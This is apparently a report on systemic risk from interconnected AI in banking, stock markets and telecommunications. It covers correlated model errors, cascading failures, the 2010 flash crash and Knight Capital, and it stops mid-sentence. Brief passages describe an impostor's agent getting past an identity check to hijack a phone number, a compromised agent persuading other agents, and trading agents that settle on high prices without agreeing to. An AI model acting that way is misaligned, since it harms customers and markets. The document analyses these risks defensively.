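# Securing Interconnected AI Systems in Banking, Stock Markets and Telecommunications

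## What AI do banks, stock markets and telecommunications networks use, and how is it connected?

Banks, stock exchanges and telecommunications operators increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) in their software. AI here means models that learn patterns from data, including the large language models behind chatbots. Some of these models look for fraud in card payments, some help fund managers choose investments, and others aim the antennas of mobile networks. An *AI component* is any such model, or a program driven by one, that does one job within a larger service.

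Securing interconnected AI systems means keeping these components from doing serious damage, whether a problem starts inside one of them or in the links between them. A single payment passes through most of these links. A bank depends on phone networks, rented computers and other banks, so a problem in any of them can reach its customers.

### One payment, from phone to settlement

Suppose a customer on a railway platform with no Wi-Fi in range buys a ticket in a phone app, using a stored card. (If the customer tapped the phone on a shop terminal instead, the terminal would send the request over its own connection.) The phone sends the ticket order by radio to a nearby mast, and the mobile operator carries it to the internet.

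AI can already help run mobile phone masts. Modern masts carry arrays of small antennas that shape and point radio beams, and software continually decides how much capacity each phone gets. The US operator Verizon is rolling out a controller for this kind of work across the country, supplied by the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson. According to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026), Verizon has used it on a live network to reshape the area that a cell covers and to steer traffic, and will test further programs that detect anomalies and explain their causes. In Ethiopia, the operator Ethio Telecom and its Chinese supplier ZTE have tested a pre-commercial system that uses AI to schedule beams. By the companies' own figures, it raised 4G capacity by 11% and users' data speeds at peak hours by 40% in initial tests.

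The order then reaches the railway's payment processor, which asks the customer's bank for authorisation through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. During authorisation, a fraud model scores the payment using the amount, the merchant, the device and the card's recent history. Under a fixed rule, the payment goes through if the score is below one threshold and fails if it is above a higher one. If the score falls in between, the bank asks the customer to confirm. Visa and Mastercard both sell this scoring, and banks also buy models from specialists such as FICO or build their own. Authorisation takes a few seconds at most, so no human reviews the decision before it takes effect.

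Banks use ordinary software, not AI, to check that an account holds enough money. They apply AI most often to customer support, anti-money-laundering checks, fraud detection and grouping clients or transactions, according to European Banking Authority data cited in a policy note on AI and systemic risk by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues. A customer who calls to complain about a failed payment may well encounter AI too, since techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026) lists fraud detection by AI agents in live contact centres among systems already in production. techUK is the UK technology industry's trade body, so its members have an interest in that claim.

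Many of these systems run in a cloud, on computers that the bank rents from another company. The cloud company is a *third party*, an outside supplier on which a regulated firm depends. The UK Treasury has named four cloud companies as critical to the country's financial system: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The designations date from 10 July 2026 (techUK, *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*). Hosting is ordinary computing rather than AI, but the same companies also sell AI services.

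The customer now has a ticket, but no money moves between banks until settlement, when the card network adds up what each bank owes the others and cancels out what it can. If one bank owes another £5 million and the other owes £4 million back, only £1 million has to move. The banks pay the difference through accounts at a settlement bank or a central bank. Settlement, too, runs on ordinary bookkeeping software. Central banks do use AI elsewhere. The Bank of England has 2,000 AI agents across 5,800 employees and expects 5,000, its chief technology officer said in Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*. He was describing tools for staff, not the ledger that moves the money.

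The beginning of the chain may change sooner than the end, because personal AI agents can make purchases on a user's behalf without anyone on the platform pressing "buy". Four UK regulators published a joint statement on these agents on 30 October 2026, and several pilots of payments by such agents have applied to test with the Financial Conduct Authority, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

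### How far adoption has gone

The most detailed recent survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the 196 firms that answered, 86% use AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between editions, and most of the detailed findings rest on the 105 firms that completed the full survey, as Legal 500 notes. Participation was also voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), and firms with an AI programme were presumably more willing to take part.

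AI adoption is very uneven among those firms. Ten of them account for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those rated "high-materiality" (roughly, those that matter most to the business), according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Almost half of the firms have ten systems or fewer. About 31% of systems are in operations and IT, and no other area has more than 11%. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, makes up 56% of systems.

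In the survey, high-materiality systems fell from 16% of the total in 2024 to around 7% in 2026, although Wraight adds that their absolute number rose. The total number of reported systems must therefore have grown by a factor of at least 16/7, or about 2.3, with firms adding some important systems and many more minor ones.

Nearly nine in ten significant banks in the euro area use generative AI, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said in a speech covered in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. EBA (2025), a publication of the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, found that 55% of surveyed banks use general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, with the detection of suspicious activity among the most common uses. The EBA's figure is lower because it covers only consumer-facing processes,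 so a bank that only gives its programmers a coding assistant counts in Lagarde's figure but not in the EBA's. Financial institutions now also use AI, including *frontier models* (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), to find weaknesses in their own systems, according to the EBA's autumn 2026 assessment, reported in Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026).

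Securities markets started more cautiously. In November 2024, around 75% of the wholesale firms the FCA surveyed used AI, mostly for internal purposes, because concerns about explainability and accountability kept it out of direct front-office work. An unnamed regulator quoted in Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026) said the situation had changed significantly since then. Seven in ten EU securities firms expect to increase their AI investment, according to a survey cited by The Brussels Times. Cecchetti and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) that asset managers use AI mainly to support human-driven investment decisions.

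According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 81% of surveyed financial firms worldwide have adopted AI at some level, and 40% describe their adoption as advanced, about twice the share among regulators. Regulators therefore generally have less experience with AI than the firms they supervise.

The best evidence for telecommunications comes from named deployments and executives' statements to reporters, which show what AI does at particular operators but not how common those uses are. At AT&T, software analyses fault reports, suggests fixes and in some cases carries out the repair. At T-Mobile, AI readjusts antennas when neighbouring sites fail. AT&T's chief technology officer, Jeremy Legg, told Reuters that handing whole networks to AI is still "years away" because complex problems need people. The industry calls that goal the *autonomous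 network*, one that configures, repairs and optimises itself with little or no human action. Operators measure progress towards it in levels, and Verizon says it is aiming for Level 4.

### Advice, fixed limits and agents

The adoption figures combine AI systems with very different powers. Some only advise, such as a model that ranks shares or drafts a reply for a person to decide what to do with. Others act within limits that people set beforehand, such as a fraud model that blocks a payment above a threshold or a program that tilts an antenna within a permitted range. An *AI agent* has more autonomy. It plans and acts through tools or other software with limited human supervision.

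By that definition, the UK survey's headline that 80% of full respondents have deployed agents is overstated. The same share said that their agents provide decision support, which is advice. Some 46% have agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% have agents that need human approval for certain actions (firms could report more than one type). Only 2%, or about two of the 105 firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. DIGIT also reports that 16% use agents for automated communication with customers, or 34% including planned deployments, while no more than 9% expect to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes within the coming year. Lagarde's figures are similar for asset managers, 5% of whom give AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

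Low figures for agent use do not show that humans make nearly all the consequential decisions, because these figures leave out the decisions firms have already handed to simpler automation. A fraud model, for example, does not plan, so it is not an agent, but it declines payments all day without human review.

### Four kinds of connection

The most visible connection is *data passed between systems*. In the ticket purchase, a score from the card network can serve as one input to the bank's own fraud model. If the card network updates its model and scores rise slightly for everybody, the bank will refuse more payments, even though nobody at the bank changed anything and both models work as intended. This example is hypothetical, but the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record complaints from members of this forum on AI in finance that suppliers often change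 their products at short notice and that firms have little control over it.

Systems can also affect one another without exchanging data directly, through their *reactions to a shared market or network*. Suppose many funds use trading models that have learned from similar data. When a price drops, each model sells, which pushes the price lower and prompts more selling. Only the price links the funds. This is called herding. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is using scenario analysis and simulations to test for it among AI systems. Herding among AI systems is a plausible risk still under study, and the example above is hypothetical. Antennas that adjust to their neighbours' adjustments are linked in a similar way.

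A *shared supplier* connects firms that may have no dealings with each other. In June 2026 a US export-control directive covered two advanced AI models, and their provider suspended access to them. European users lost both abruptly, Lagarde said in the speech that The Brussels Times covered. Access to one, a general-use model, came back weeks later, while the other remained open only to organisations that the US administration had vetted. A legal order to one company affected all its customers at once, although no AI had malfunctioned. Finance has many such shared suppliers. In the UK survey, the three largest cloud companies account for 79% of reported cloud relationships.

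The last type of connection is *physical dependence*. A fraud model needs a data centre, the data centre needs electricity, and the customer's phone needs a working mast. When Winter Storm Fern struck the United States in January 2026, T-Mobile's self-organising network restored coverage to about 66% of customers within an hour and 90% within eight hours, mostly before the power returned, its chief technology officer John Saw told Reuters. By the company's account, automation shortened the outage, but software can only redirect antennas that still have a source of power.

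### Words for how the whole can fail

These connections make payments, markets and phone networks a *complex system*, one whose overall behaviour depends on interactions among its parts and cannot be predicted from the parts alone. An engineer could test the card network's model and the bank's model separately, pass both, and still miss the jump in refusals described above.

*Systemic risk* is the risk that a disturbance disables a whole system or a large part of it, beyond the firm where it began. Cecchetti and colleagues list five sources of it in finance, all older than AI:

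- institutions owe money that customers can withdraw at once, but hold assets that are slow to sell;
- many institutions face the same risk factor;
- institutions have complicated exposures to one another;
- a critical service has very few suppliers;
- institutions borrow heavily relative to their own funds.

They argue that AI can make each of these worse, for instance by speeding up reactions or leading many firms to similar decisions. They reason from these mechanisms and do not measure how much extra risk AI has added so far. They think recalibrating existing rules, such as those on capital and liquidity, would probably be enough to keep the financial system resilient.

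A *common-mode failure* occurs when several parts fail together because of a shared cause, such as the same model or supplier. The sudden loss of the two models in June came close to being one. In a *cascade*, each failure makes the next more likely. For example, when a mast goes down, its phones switch to the neighbouring mast, which then overloads. A *feedback loop* is a process whose output returns as its input and strengthens or dampens the process. In the herding example, the falling price leads to further falls. A thermostat dampens changes in temperature, and a bank dampens complaints if it loosens its fraud threshold when they pile up.

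*Monoculture* means that many organisations rely on the same or very similar models, data or software. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field holds the same variety. The obvious remedy is variety, with different banks using different models. It may help less than one would hope. According to the Bank of England minutes, members of the forum thought that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies could cause correlated failures within and between firms even where the underlying models differ. Two banks with different fraud models in the same data centre still go dark together. (How much sharing raises the chance of joint failure is a matter of probability, which the next section works out.)

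### Security and harmlessness

*Security* is a system's ability to withstand deliberate attack, misuse and tampering. *Harmlessness* means that the system does not cause unacceptable harm to customers, the public or other systems, even when nobody attacks it and it works as designed. A system can have either property without the other.

A fraud model can block more honest payments than fraudulent ones even when no criminal has fooled or tampered with it. In an example with invented numbers but a general effect, a bank handles a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The model catches 900 of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments, or 9,990. The bank therefore blocks 10,890 payments, about 92% of them honest. If it also freezes the card each time, thousands of people lose access to their money even though the model meets its specification. If a customer's second bank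 bought the same model, the second card may fail too. The bank could raise the threshold for flagging a payment to spare more honest customers, but then more fraud would get through.

Conversely, a system can be harmless until someone attacks it. For example, a phone company might let customers' personal AI agents manage their accounts. This works well for honest users, but an impostor's agent that got past the identity check could move the victim's number to another phone and receive the one-time codes that many banks send by text message. Reuters reports that AT&T is working on how to verify that a third-party agent asking for access to an account really acts for the customer.

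The two cases call for different *assurance*, the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a claim about a system. Hiring people to break in would expose the weak identity check but not the 9,990 honest payments that were blocked. The bank would discover those only by checking afterwards how many of the payments it blocked were genuine.

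## How can the whole fail when every part works?

Testing a single component shows how it handles its own inputs, but not what happens when a hundred banks get the same wrong answer on the same morning, or when working servers have to take over the load of failed ones. Such failures are older than AI, and most of the theory about them comes from power stations, credit markets and ordinary computing.

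The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He sorted systems by two properties. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last with little slack, so nobody can pause the process to work out what has gone wrong. A dam is tightly coupled but easy to understand, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can go unresolved for weeks without harming another.

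Perrow argued that a system with both properties will have a serious accident sooner or later, however careful its operators are, because small faults will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw. He also warned that extra safety devices can add to the danger, as each is one more part that can interact with the rest. (Other researchers disagreed. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found organisations that had run such systems for years with very few accidents.)

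Card authorisation has both of Perrow's properties to some degree. Several firms' models use one another's outputs, and the exchange finishes in seconds without human involvement. Settlement between banks comes later, which leaves staff some time to find a mistake. But Perrow offered no way to calculate how much more dangerous one system is than another. Four simple mathematical models allow at least rough calculations. They apply equally to AI, ordinary software and people.

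### Errors that coincide

Suppose N firms each use a model that makes an error on a given day with probability p. The average number of firms in error is Np, whether or not their errors are related. The spread around that average depends on r, the correlation between any two firms' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two firms always err together.

variance of the number of errors = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

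Each firm contributes p(1 − p) to the variance on its own, and another r × p(1 − p) through its pairing with each of the N − 1 other firms.

With 100 firms and p = 1%, the average is one error a day whatever the value of r. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance, which measures the typical swing) is about 1 when r = 0. When r = 0.2, the bracket equals 20.8 and the standard deviation rises to about 4.5.

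For example, suppose a shared fault occurs on about one day in 21 and gives each firm a 20.8% chance of an error, while no firm errs on other days. Each firm still errs on 1% of days, and r is 0.2, but the errors come about 21 at a time. If the firms erred independently, ten or more would err on the same day less than once in ten million days. With the shared fault, this happens about every three weeks. An auditor examining any single firm would find the same 1% error rate in both cases.

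Adding firms does not solve this problem. The share of firms in error approaches 1% as N grows if errors are independent, but if they are correlated at r = 0.2, the standard deviation of that share never falls below about 4.4 percentage points, even with a million firms.

The formula requires every firm to have the same p and every pair the same r. Even then, a supervisor who knew only p and r could not tell how many firms would err on the worst days. Suppose that all 100 firms err together on one day in 500, and that on other days each errs independently with a probability of 0.8%. Then p is again 1% and r is again almost exactly 0.2, but all 100 firms now err on the worst day.

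### How similar are the errors of language models?

Researchers have measured r for language models answering test questions, a setting quite different from banks' use of fraud or trading models. The tests are still relevant to the common assumption that firms gain independence by buying from different providers.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives the most direct figures. It recorded which questions each of 15 frontier models got wrong. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on one set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of roughly 0.38 to 0.65 among five models on 500 calculation problems. With a correlation of 0.4 between the 100 firms above, the standard deviation would be 6.3.

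Changing provider may not lower r by much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between judges in Google's Gemini family. Pairing a frontier judge with an open-weight one (a model whose parameters anyone can download) lowered the correlation to 0.07. So a gap in capability lowered the correlation far more than changing provider did. However, the open-weight judges were less accurate on this test, and the more independent mixtures did not always perform best when the judges voted.

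*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture.

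This agreement rate is different from r in the formula. Two models might seldom fail on the same question and still choose the same wrong answer whenever they do. The agreement rate still matters for markets, because firms that make the same mistake will tend to act in the same direction.

A firm gains less from asking several models and taking the majority answer when the models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but nobody could have known which one to trust.

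Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs. Each firm picked a language model at random, used it to rank the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If every firm had ranked at random, the figure would have been 0.75 to the power of 20, or 0.3%. Lenders that screen customers with language models could plausibly all reject the same people, though the simulation did not cover lending.

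Correlations are even higher for numerical estimates. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports 0.83 for 15 small models that estimated quantities, but questions with extremely large or small answers inflate that number, and methods less sensitive to extremes give 0.64 to 0.67.

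Nobody has established why models fail together. Part of the cause may be that some questions are hard for every model, so even models with nothing in common would fail on them together. That would not make banks any safer, since an unusual payment is presumably hard for every bank's model too.

Even a well-measured r can understate the risk that all the models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, all 15 models were wrong together on about 3% of questions, far more than a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted. To match the observed rate, the correlation in the statistical model had to be raised to 0.88 on the first set of questions and 0.64 on the harder set. The gap remained when the pool contained only one model per provider family. Credit traders know the same problem from bundles of loans, where correlations fitted to ordinary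 times understate how many borrowers default together in bad times.

### Load that moves to the survivors

Many parts can fail without a shared cause if each failed part's work passes to the others. Suppose ten servers, each with a capacity of 100 requests a second, share a load of 850, or 85 each. If one fails, the other nine carry about 94 each and stay within capacity. If two fail, the remaining eight would have to carry about 106 each, which is more than they can handle, so all eight fail even though none of them had a defect.

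In general, if each of N servers carries load L and m of them fail, each remaining server must carry NL/(N − m). If each server has capacity C, the whole group fails once m exceeds N(1 − L/C). For the ten servers, that limit is 1.5, so the group survives one failure but not two. At a load of 75 instead of 85, it would survive two failures but not three. Software that tunes a network for efficiency, with or without AI, can use up this spare capacity while every daily report shows better performance.

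The arithmetic assumes that the surviving servers share the load equally, that a server stops working above its limit and that demand stays the same. Real operators often do better, because they can turn away some requests to protect the rest, but they can also do worse if customers retry failed requests. If retries add 10% to the traffic, the nine survivors of a single breakdown face about 104 each, and one failure is now enough to bring down all ten. In many more elaborate versions, load moves only to neighbours or overload spreads across a map. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) surveys the field.

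### Chains of triggered events

Retries can also feed back into the system that caused them. Suppose that a fraud model wrongly declines a card. The customer tries again, and because the model treats repeated attempts as suspicious, some of the retries lead to further declines. (The example is hypothetical, but the model in it is an AI component that works as its makers intended.) If each decline triggers n more on average, the expected total from one original mistake is

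1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n), for n below 1.

The total is 2 when n = 0.5, 10 when n = 0.9, and 100 when n = 0.99. When n is 1 or more, the total has no finite value. Above 1, a chain may continue until something outside the formula ends it, such as customers giving up or an engineer switching the model off.

When n is close to 1, a small change in it has a large effect. An update that moved n from 0.9 to 0.99 would multiply the damage tenfold, yet a test of single decisions might barely detect the change. A run of quiet days is also weak evidence of safety. If n = 0.9 and the number of events each event triggers follows the usual Poisson distribution, about 41% of original mistakes trigger nothing, while a few very long chains raise the average length to ten.

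The formula treats n as fixed and all events as alike. In a real market, n would probably rise as traders grew nervous and fall when the exchange halted trading. In the 2010 flash crash, which the next section examines, ordinary trading programs reacted to one another in roughly this way.

### Networks that depend on each other

In 2003 a blackout hit Italy, where power stations relied on a communications network for control and the network's servers relied on the stations for electricity. No AI was involved. The blackout became the standard illustration for a model by the physicists Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009; published in *Nature* in 2010).

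The model has two networks, A and B, and pairs each node in A with one node in B. A node works only if its partner works and it still has a path to the main cluster of its own network. When some nodes of A are removed at random, their partners in B fail at once. This cuts other nodes of B off from B's main cluster, so those nodes and their partners in A fail too, which breaks up A further. The failures pass back and forth until they stop or no working nodes are left.

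Let k be the average number of links per node within each network, x the share of nodes that survive the initial damage and S the share still working at the end. For a single large random network,

S = x(1 − e^(−kS)),

where the bracket is the chance that a node has a link into the main cluster. With two dependent networks, a node needs such a link in both, so the bracket counts twice:

S = x(1 − e^(−kS))².

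Squaring the bracket makes the collapse sudden. In a single network, S shrinks smoothly to zero as x falls to 1/k. In the pair, a small cluster cannot sustain itself, because the square of a small number is much smaller than the number itself. The working share therefore drops from a substantial size to zero when x has fallen only to about 2.46/k.

With k = 4, a single network keeps a main cluster until it has lost 75% of its nodes. The pair collapses after a loss of about 39%, when the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from about 31% to zero.

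Buldyrev and colleagues derived the threshold exactly for infinitely large random networks, and their simulations of finite ones match it closely. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews simulations with 128,000 nodes just below the threshold. In these simulations, the working cluster hardly shrinks for many rounds and then suddenly vanishes. An operator who saw so little change for many rounds might well conclude that the worst was over.

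A single network with a few very well-connected hubs withstands random damage better than one without them. But when two networks depend on each other, a hub may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node fails. This makes interdependent networks with hubs more fragile than those without them.

How suddenly the networks collapse depends on the share of nodes that rely on the other network. Havlin and colleagues report a sudden collapse when 80% of nodes do, but a gradual one when only 10% do. Emergency power supplies at servers can lower that share. The well-known pictures of the Italian blackout spreading come from running the model on a map of the real power grid. The researchers connected each server to the nearest power station, so the pictures show how such a cascade could unfold rather than what happened that night.

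### What changes when the parts are AI agents

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) is the fullest attempt to apply this mathematics to AI. It studies a fleet of AI agents whose actions affect one another. Nagaraj and Lee are economists in the US central banking system, but they do not write on behalf of the Federal Reserve. They call the work preliminary and disclose that they used generative AI tools in producing the text.

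They prove that a shared shock stays dangerous however many agents there are. In one example, each agent causes an average harm of 0.15 in a normal episode, and in 3% of episodes a fault in the shared model adds 1 to each agent's harm. Average harm per agent across all episodes is then 0.18, but in the worst 5% of episodes it is 0.75 for a large fleet, because the fault occurs in three-fifths of them. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752, which confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real agents, because the simulation uses the same assumptions as the proof.

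Another of their proofs concerns contagion, for example when an attacker takes over one agent and uses its access to reach others. If each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out. If the average is above one, the outbreak can reach a large part of the fleet, about 80% when the average is two.

Agents that read each other's messages add a second route for trouble to spread, since a compromised agent can talk others into a harmful action without breaking into them. Suppose each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.8 others through technical links and 0.4 through persuasion. Either route alone would be safe because its average is below 1, but together they total 1.2, and an outbreak can then reach 31% of the fleet. A security team that audited only the technical links would have declared the system safe. These averages can be added, however,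 only if a persuaded agent can then spread the trouble by both routes. If it can spread it only by persuasion, the outcome depends on the larger average, 0.8, and this fleet stays safe.

The factor 1/(1 − n) also appears in their work for agents that copy each other. If an agent passes on a fraction λ of its peers' average behaviour, the harm from a shared shock is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ), so λ = 0.5 doubles it. In a large fleet, constant copying enlarges existing shared risk but creates no new shared risk.

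Their most surprising theorem drops that constancy. If agents copy each other more in a crisis than in calm times, the whole fleet can swing together even though every agent runs on a different model and they have no common fault. With λ at 0.1 normally and 0.6 in the 3% of episodes that count as a crisis, average harm is about 0.17 overall and 0.29 in the worst 5% of episodes. Using different models would do nothing about this. (A later section weighs deliberate diversity as a safeguard.)

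The theorem is proved, but it rests on an assumption that Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture. The closest evidence they cite, a 2025 herding experiment by Hansen and Lee, mostly counts against that assumption. Off-the-shelf language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals in the original version of the experiment. When the researchers told the models to maximise profit, some began to follow the crowd. No experiment has yet tested whether models follow the crowd more under stress.

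Nagaraj and Lee prove one of the monograph's main policy claims, that detection after the fact cannot reduce irreversible harm and only prevention or cutting shared exposure can. But they assume that detection acts after the harmful step is complete. They would count a check that could hold a large transfer for an hour as prevention, so the theorem shows less than it may seem to about which real controls work.

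Cecchetti and colleagues, whose five sources of systemic risk appear in the previous section, discuss similar problems without equations. Their concern about speed resembles Perrow's concern about tight coupling, because a faster process is harder to stop.

The four formulas leave out sudden changes of belief that many people share. AI models learn from past data, which contain little about rare disasters, so many firms may underestimate extreme losses in the same way. If news showed that they were wrong, they could all revise their estimates and sell at once, even before any disaster occurred. People also tend to abandon an algorithm quickly after seeing it err, so one visible mistake could lead many users to drop a popular model suddenly. Both ideas are conjectures.

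*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) is more exploratory still. The three researchers, from the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, worked through invented scenarios in an electricity grid and a social welfare system and sorted the risks they found into types. Some carry over easily to finance, such as trading agents that herd or that settle on high prices without agreeing to. Another is a market that turns chaotic because its agents differ, which suggests that variety doesn't always have a calming effect. Scenarios like these can show that a failure is conceivable, and a list of them is a good place to start a test plan, but they give no grounds for estimating how often the failure would occur in a bank or a phone network, neither of which the paper covered.

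### Too simple to predict real failures?

Engineers have good reason to distrust these models as forecasts, because firms differ in size, companies plan their networks instead of linking nodes at random, and staff step in when things go wrong. In the load example, the model is too pessimistic because real operators shed traffic. For language models, the standard calculation was too optimistic and failed to predict most of the joint failures.

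Better data would help only to a point. Even with a correct model and an estimate that placed a market's n between 0.85 and 0.95, the expected chain could be anywhere from about 7 to 20 events long, a threefold uncertainty. The problem is worse for shared shocks. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a supervisor may have seen only one fleet-wide failure, or none, so the most important number is also the hardest to estimate. All the numbers in their examples are illustrative.

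Different causes can produce the same pattern of failures. If 20 banks go wrong on one day, they may share a fault, a failure may have spread from one to the next, or their agents may have copied each other. Daily totals cannot distinguish these causes, which need different remedies. Replacing a shared model would fix the first but might do nothing for the other two. To tell them apart, somebody would have to deliberately change one thing, such as which agents may send messages to which, and observe the effect.

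I think the objection defeats the models as forecasts and leaves their main use untouched.

A counterexample does not have to be realistic. The example of 100 firms with a 1% error rate shows that a system can be unsafe even when each part has passed its own test, and the example of the ten servers shows that a system that survived one breakdown may not survive two.

The models also show what someone would need to measure: the correlation between firms' errors, the spare capacity left after a loss, the number of further events that each event triggers, and the share of nodes that cannot work without the other network. Counts of AI systems and suppliers, such as those in the Bank of England's survey, do not provide any of these measurements.

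## What happens when trading systems react to one another?

Trading firms let software make decisions long before they used modern AI, and two failures involving ordinary programs with fixed rules are still the standard examples of what can go wrong. In 2010, programs that were working as their owners intended drove prices down together. In 2012, a single firm made a mistake while installing an update.

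### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). CNNMoney (2010) reported that markets were already under stress that day over European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that traders use to bet on the S&P 500 index of US shares. It wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned.

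The seller could have sold the contracts as one block or had a person manage the sale. Instead, it used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Such a rule sensibly keeps a big order small compared with the market around it. But it relies on the assumption that heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, which was wrong that afternoon.

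The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold much for long. They soon began to sell too. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the combined selling pushed the futures down by about 3%. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares to offset them, which pushed down share prices as well.

With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The program's rule counted all of this as volume, so these trades alone would have added about 2,400 contracts (9% of 27,000) to its sales over the next minute.

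This is a feedback loop like those in the previous section, where n is the number of further events that each event triggers. Each time a contract changed hands in one minute, the program sold another 0.09 of a contract in the next, so n exceeds 1 if each contract the program sells changes hands more than 11 times.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, and traders' standing offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through. The pause came exactly when the contract reached its low for the day, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011). Prices then recovered as buyers returned. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies had dropped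 more than 600 points within 15 minutes and closed 347 points down, the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported. (A later section covers trading halts as a safeguard.)

Economists who later studied the trading records concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. They found that these firms traded much as they had on the three previous days. The selling program also followed its instructions. Testing either kind of program on a normal day would probably have revealed nothing wrong.

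### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its failure began with a real fault, which the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out in detail. (Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

Knight was updating the software that sent its orders to exchanges. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The code had to go onto eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work.

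On 1 August, customers' orders that reached the eighth server switched Power Peg back on. The function split each order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It should have stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the counter that tracked those shares in 2005 and had not retested Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

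Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there too. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million.

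The failure affected other firms through prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's own trades made up over half of the volume. Still, the cause lay inside one company, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the failure. No server had been missed in 2010, so the same check would not have helped then.

### What learning adds to fixed rules

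A careful engineer could have read the 9% rule and worked out how it might behave in a market full of fast resellers. Programs that learn their own strategies are harder to check in this way. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions, receives a reward such as trading profit, and comes to favour the actions that have paid best. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, write the goal of each such trader as

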